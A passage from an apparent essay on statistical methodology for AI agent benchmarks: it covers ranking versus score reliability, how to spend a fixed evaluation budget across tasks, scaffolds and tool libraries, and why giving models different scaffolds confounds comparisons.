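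The chosen tasks are also part of the full benchmark, which guarantees some agreement. If all agents were equally good and their results on different tasks were independent and equally variable, the correlation between their scores on $k$ tasks and on all $m$ would still be $\sqrt{k/m}$. For the 39 tasks chosen from Terminal-Bench's 89, that is 0.66, which is a better baseline than zero. The measured correlation of 0.98 is much higher, so the selection clearly works.

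Ndzomga's main results don't conflict with those of Hardy and colleagues, because Ndzomga ranks agents and Hardy and colleagues' low reliabilities are for models. On Online-Mind2Web, Ndzomga's filter ranked the agents in a held-out scaffold with a correlation of 0.91. Hardy and colleagues likewise found a high reliability on that benchmark for pairs of model and scaffold (0.974), but a reliability of only 0.148 for models.

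Both studies also found scores less dependable than rankings. A reliability coefficient for scores has three more error terms:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_T}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma^2_S}{n_S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{TS}}{n_T n_S}$$

The difficulty of the tasks, the quality of the scaffolds, and how well particular scaffolds suit particular tasks raise or lower all models' scores together. This can change whether a model passes a fixed threshold, but not which model is ahead. Hardy and colleagues found that scores on several HAL benchmarks had a reliability close to zero.

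The studies differ over why rankings are stable. Ndzomga suggests that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, and that scaffolds tuned for particular models may be a minority. This is plausible for models far apart in ability, but the held-out test doesn't check it, and leaderboards matter mostly for comparing models of similar ability. A direct test would take models that ran in several of Terminal-Bench's 23 scaffolds and compare how they rank in each.

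### How to spend a fixed budget

The claim an evaluator wants to make determines what to add:

| Claim | Where extra money helps most |
|---|---|
| Product A beats product B at this kind of work | Tasks, then repeated runs |
| Model A beats model B whatever the scaffold | Scaffolds, with both models in each |
| Model A is better across many kinds of work | Benchmarks and scaffolds, with few tasks in each |
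| This tool library helps this model in this scaffold | Tasks and runs, with and without the tools |
| Tools help this model | Tool sources |
| Tools help weak models most | Tool sources, and models of varied strength |

Building another tool library costs more than running another task, so the best plan depends on prices too. Let $C$ be the cost of adding a library and $c$ the cost of testing one task with and without it. Let $\sigma^2_U$ be the variance of the true gain between libraries, and $\sigma^2_d$ the variance of the result on a single task. For a fixed budget, the standard error of the average gain is smallest when each library is tested on about

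$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_d}{\sigma^2_U}}$$

tasks. Suppose that a library costs $200 and a pair of runs $1. The gains from different libraries have a standard deviation of 8 points, close to what the three frameworks showed, and the two arms disagree on 20% of tasks, so $\sigma^2_d$ is 2,000 in squared percentage points. The formula then gives 79 tasks. If each library gets its own random tasks, $2,800 buys:

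| Plan | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|
| 1 library, 2,600 tasks | 8.0 points |
| 3 libraries, 733 tasks each | 4.7 points |
| 10 libraries, 80 tasks each | 3.0 points |
| 13 libraries, 15 tasks each | 3.9 points |

The first plan is the right choice for anyone who cares about only one library, because it measures that library's gain to within 0.9 points. It works poorly for a claim about tools in general, and the evaluator couldn't detect the problem, because estimating the variation between libraries requires testing at least two.

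The same formula gives the number of runs per task if $C$ is the cost of writing a task and the variances are those between runs and between tasks. In the WALT example, the run-to-run variances of the two arms added up to 0.15, and the variance of the true gain between tasks was 0.05. If a new task costs ten times as much as a pair of runs, the best number is $\sqrt{10 \times 3}$, or five to six runs per arm.

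The evidence that tools help weak models most also depends on how many tool sources are tested. In Lou and colleagues' study, averaged over both benchmarks, GPT-5-nano's gain exceeded GPT-5's by 7.1 points with WALT's tools, 4.7 with SkillWeaver's and about 0.5 with Hybrid-Agent's. Treating the three sources as a sample gives an average difference of 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +12. Testing more tasks would hardly narrow that interval. Testing more models would help separate strength from the other differences between GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, because a trend across many models is better evidence about strength than a comparison of two.

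An evaluator who can't afford to run every combination of model, scaffold and task should still give all models the same scaffolds and tasks. If Claude models run only in Claude Code and GPT models only in Codex, any gap in their scores reflects both the models and the scaffolds, and no statistical method can separate the two effects. Running each model in both scaffolds on half as many tasks avoids this problem and costs about the same.

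Ndzomga's filter could free up money for the second scaffold, since it would cut the typical cost of running one agent on six HAL benchmarks from about $720 to $280. The filter needs results from 5 to 10 earlier agents on the full benchmark, and it doesn't give usable absolute scores. An evaluator with no earlier results can run a small pilot on every combination of a few models, scaffolds and tool sources to get a first estimate of the variances before spending most of the budget.
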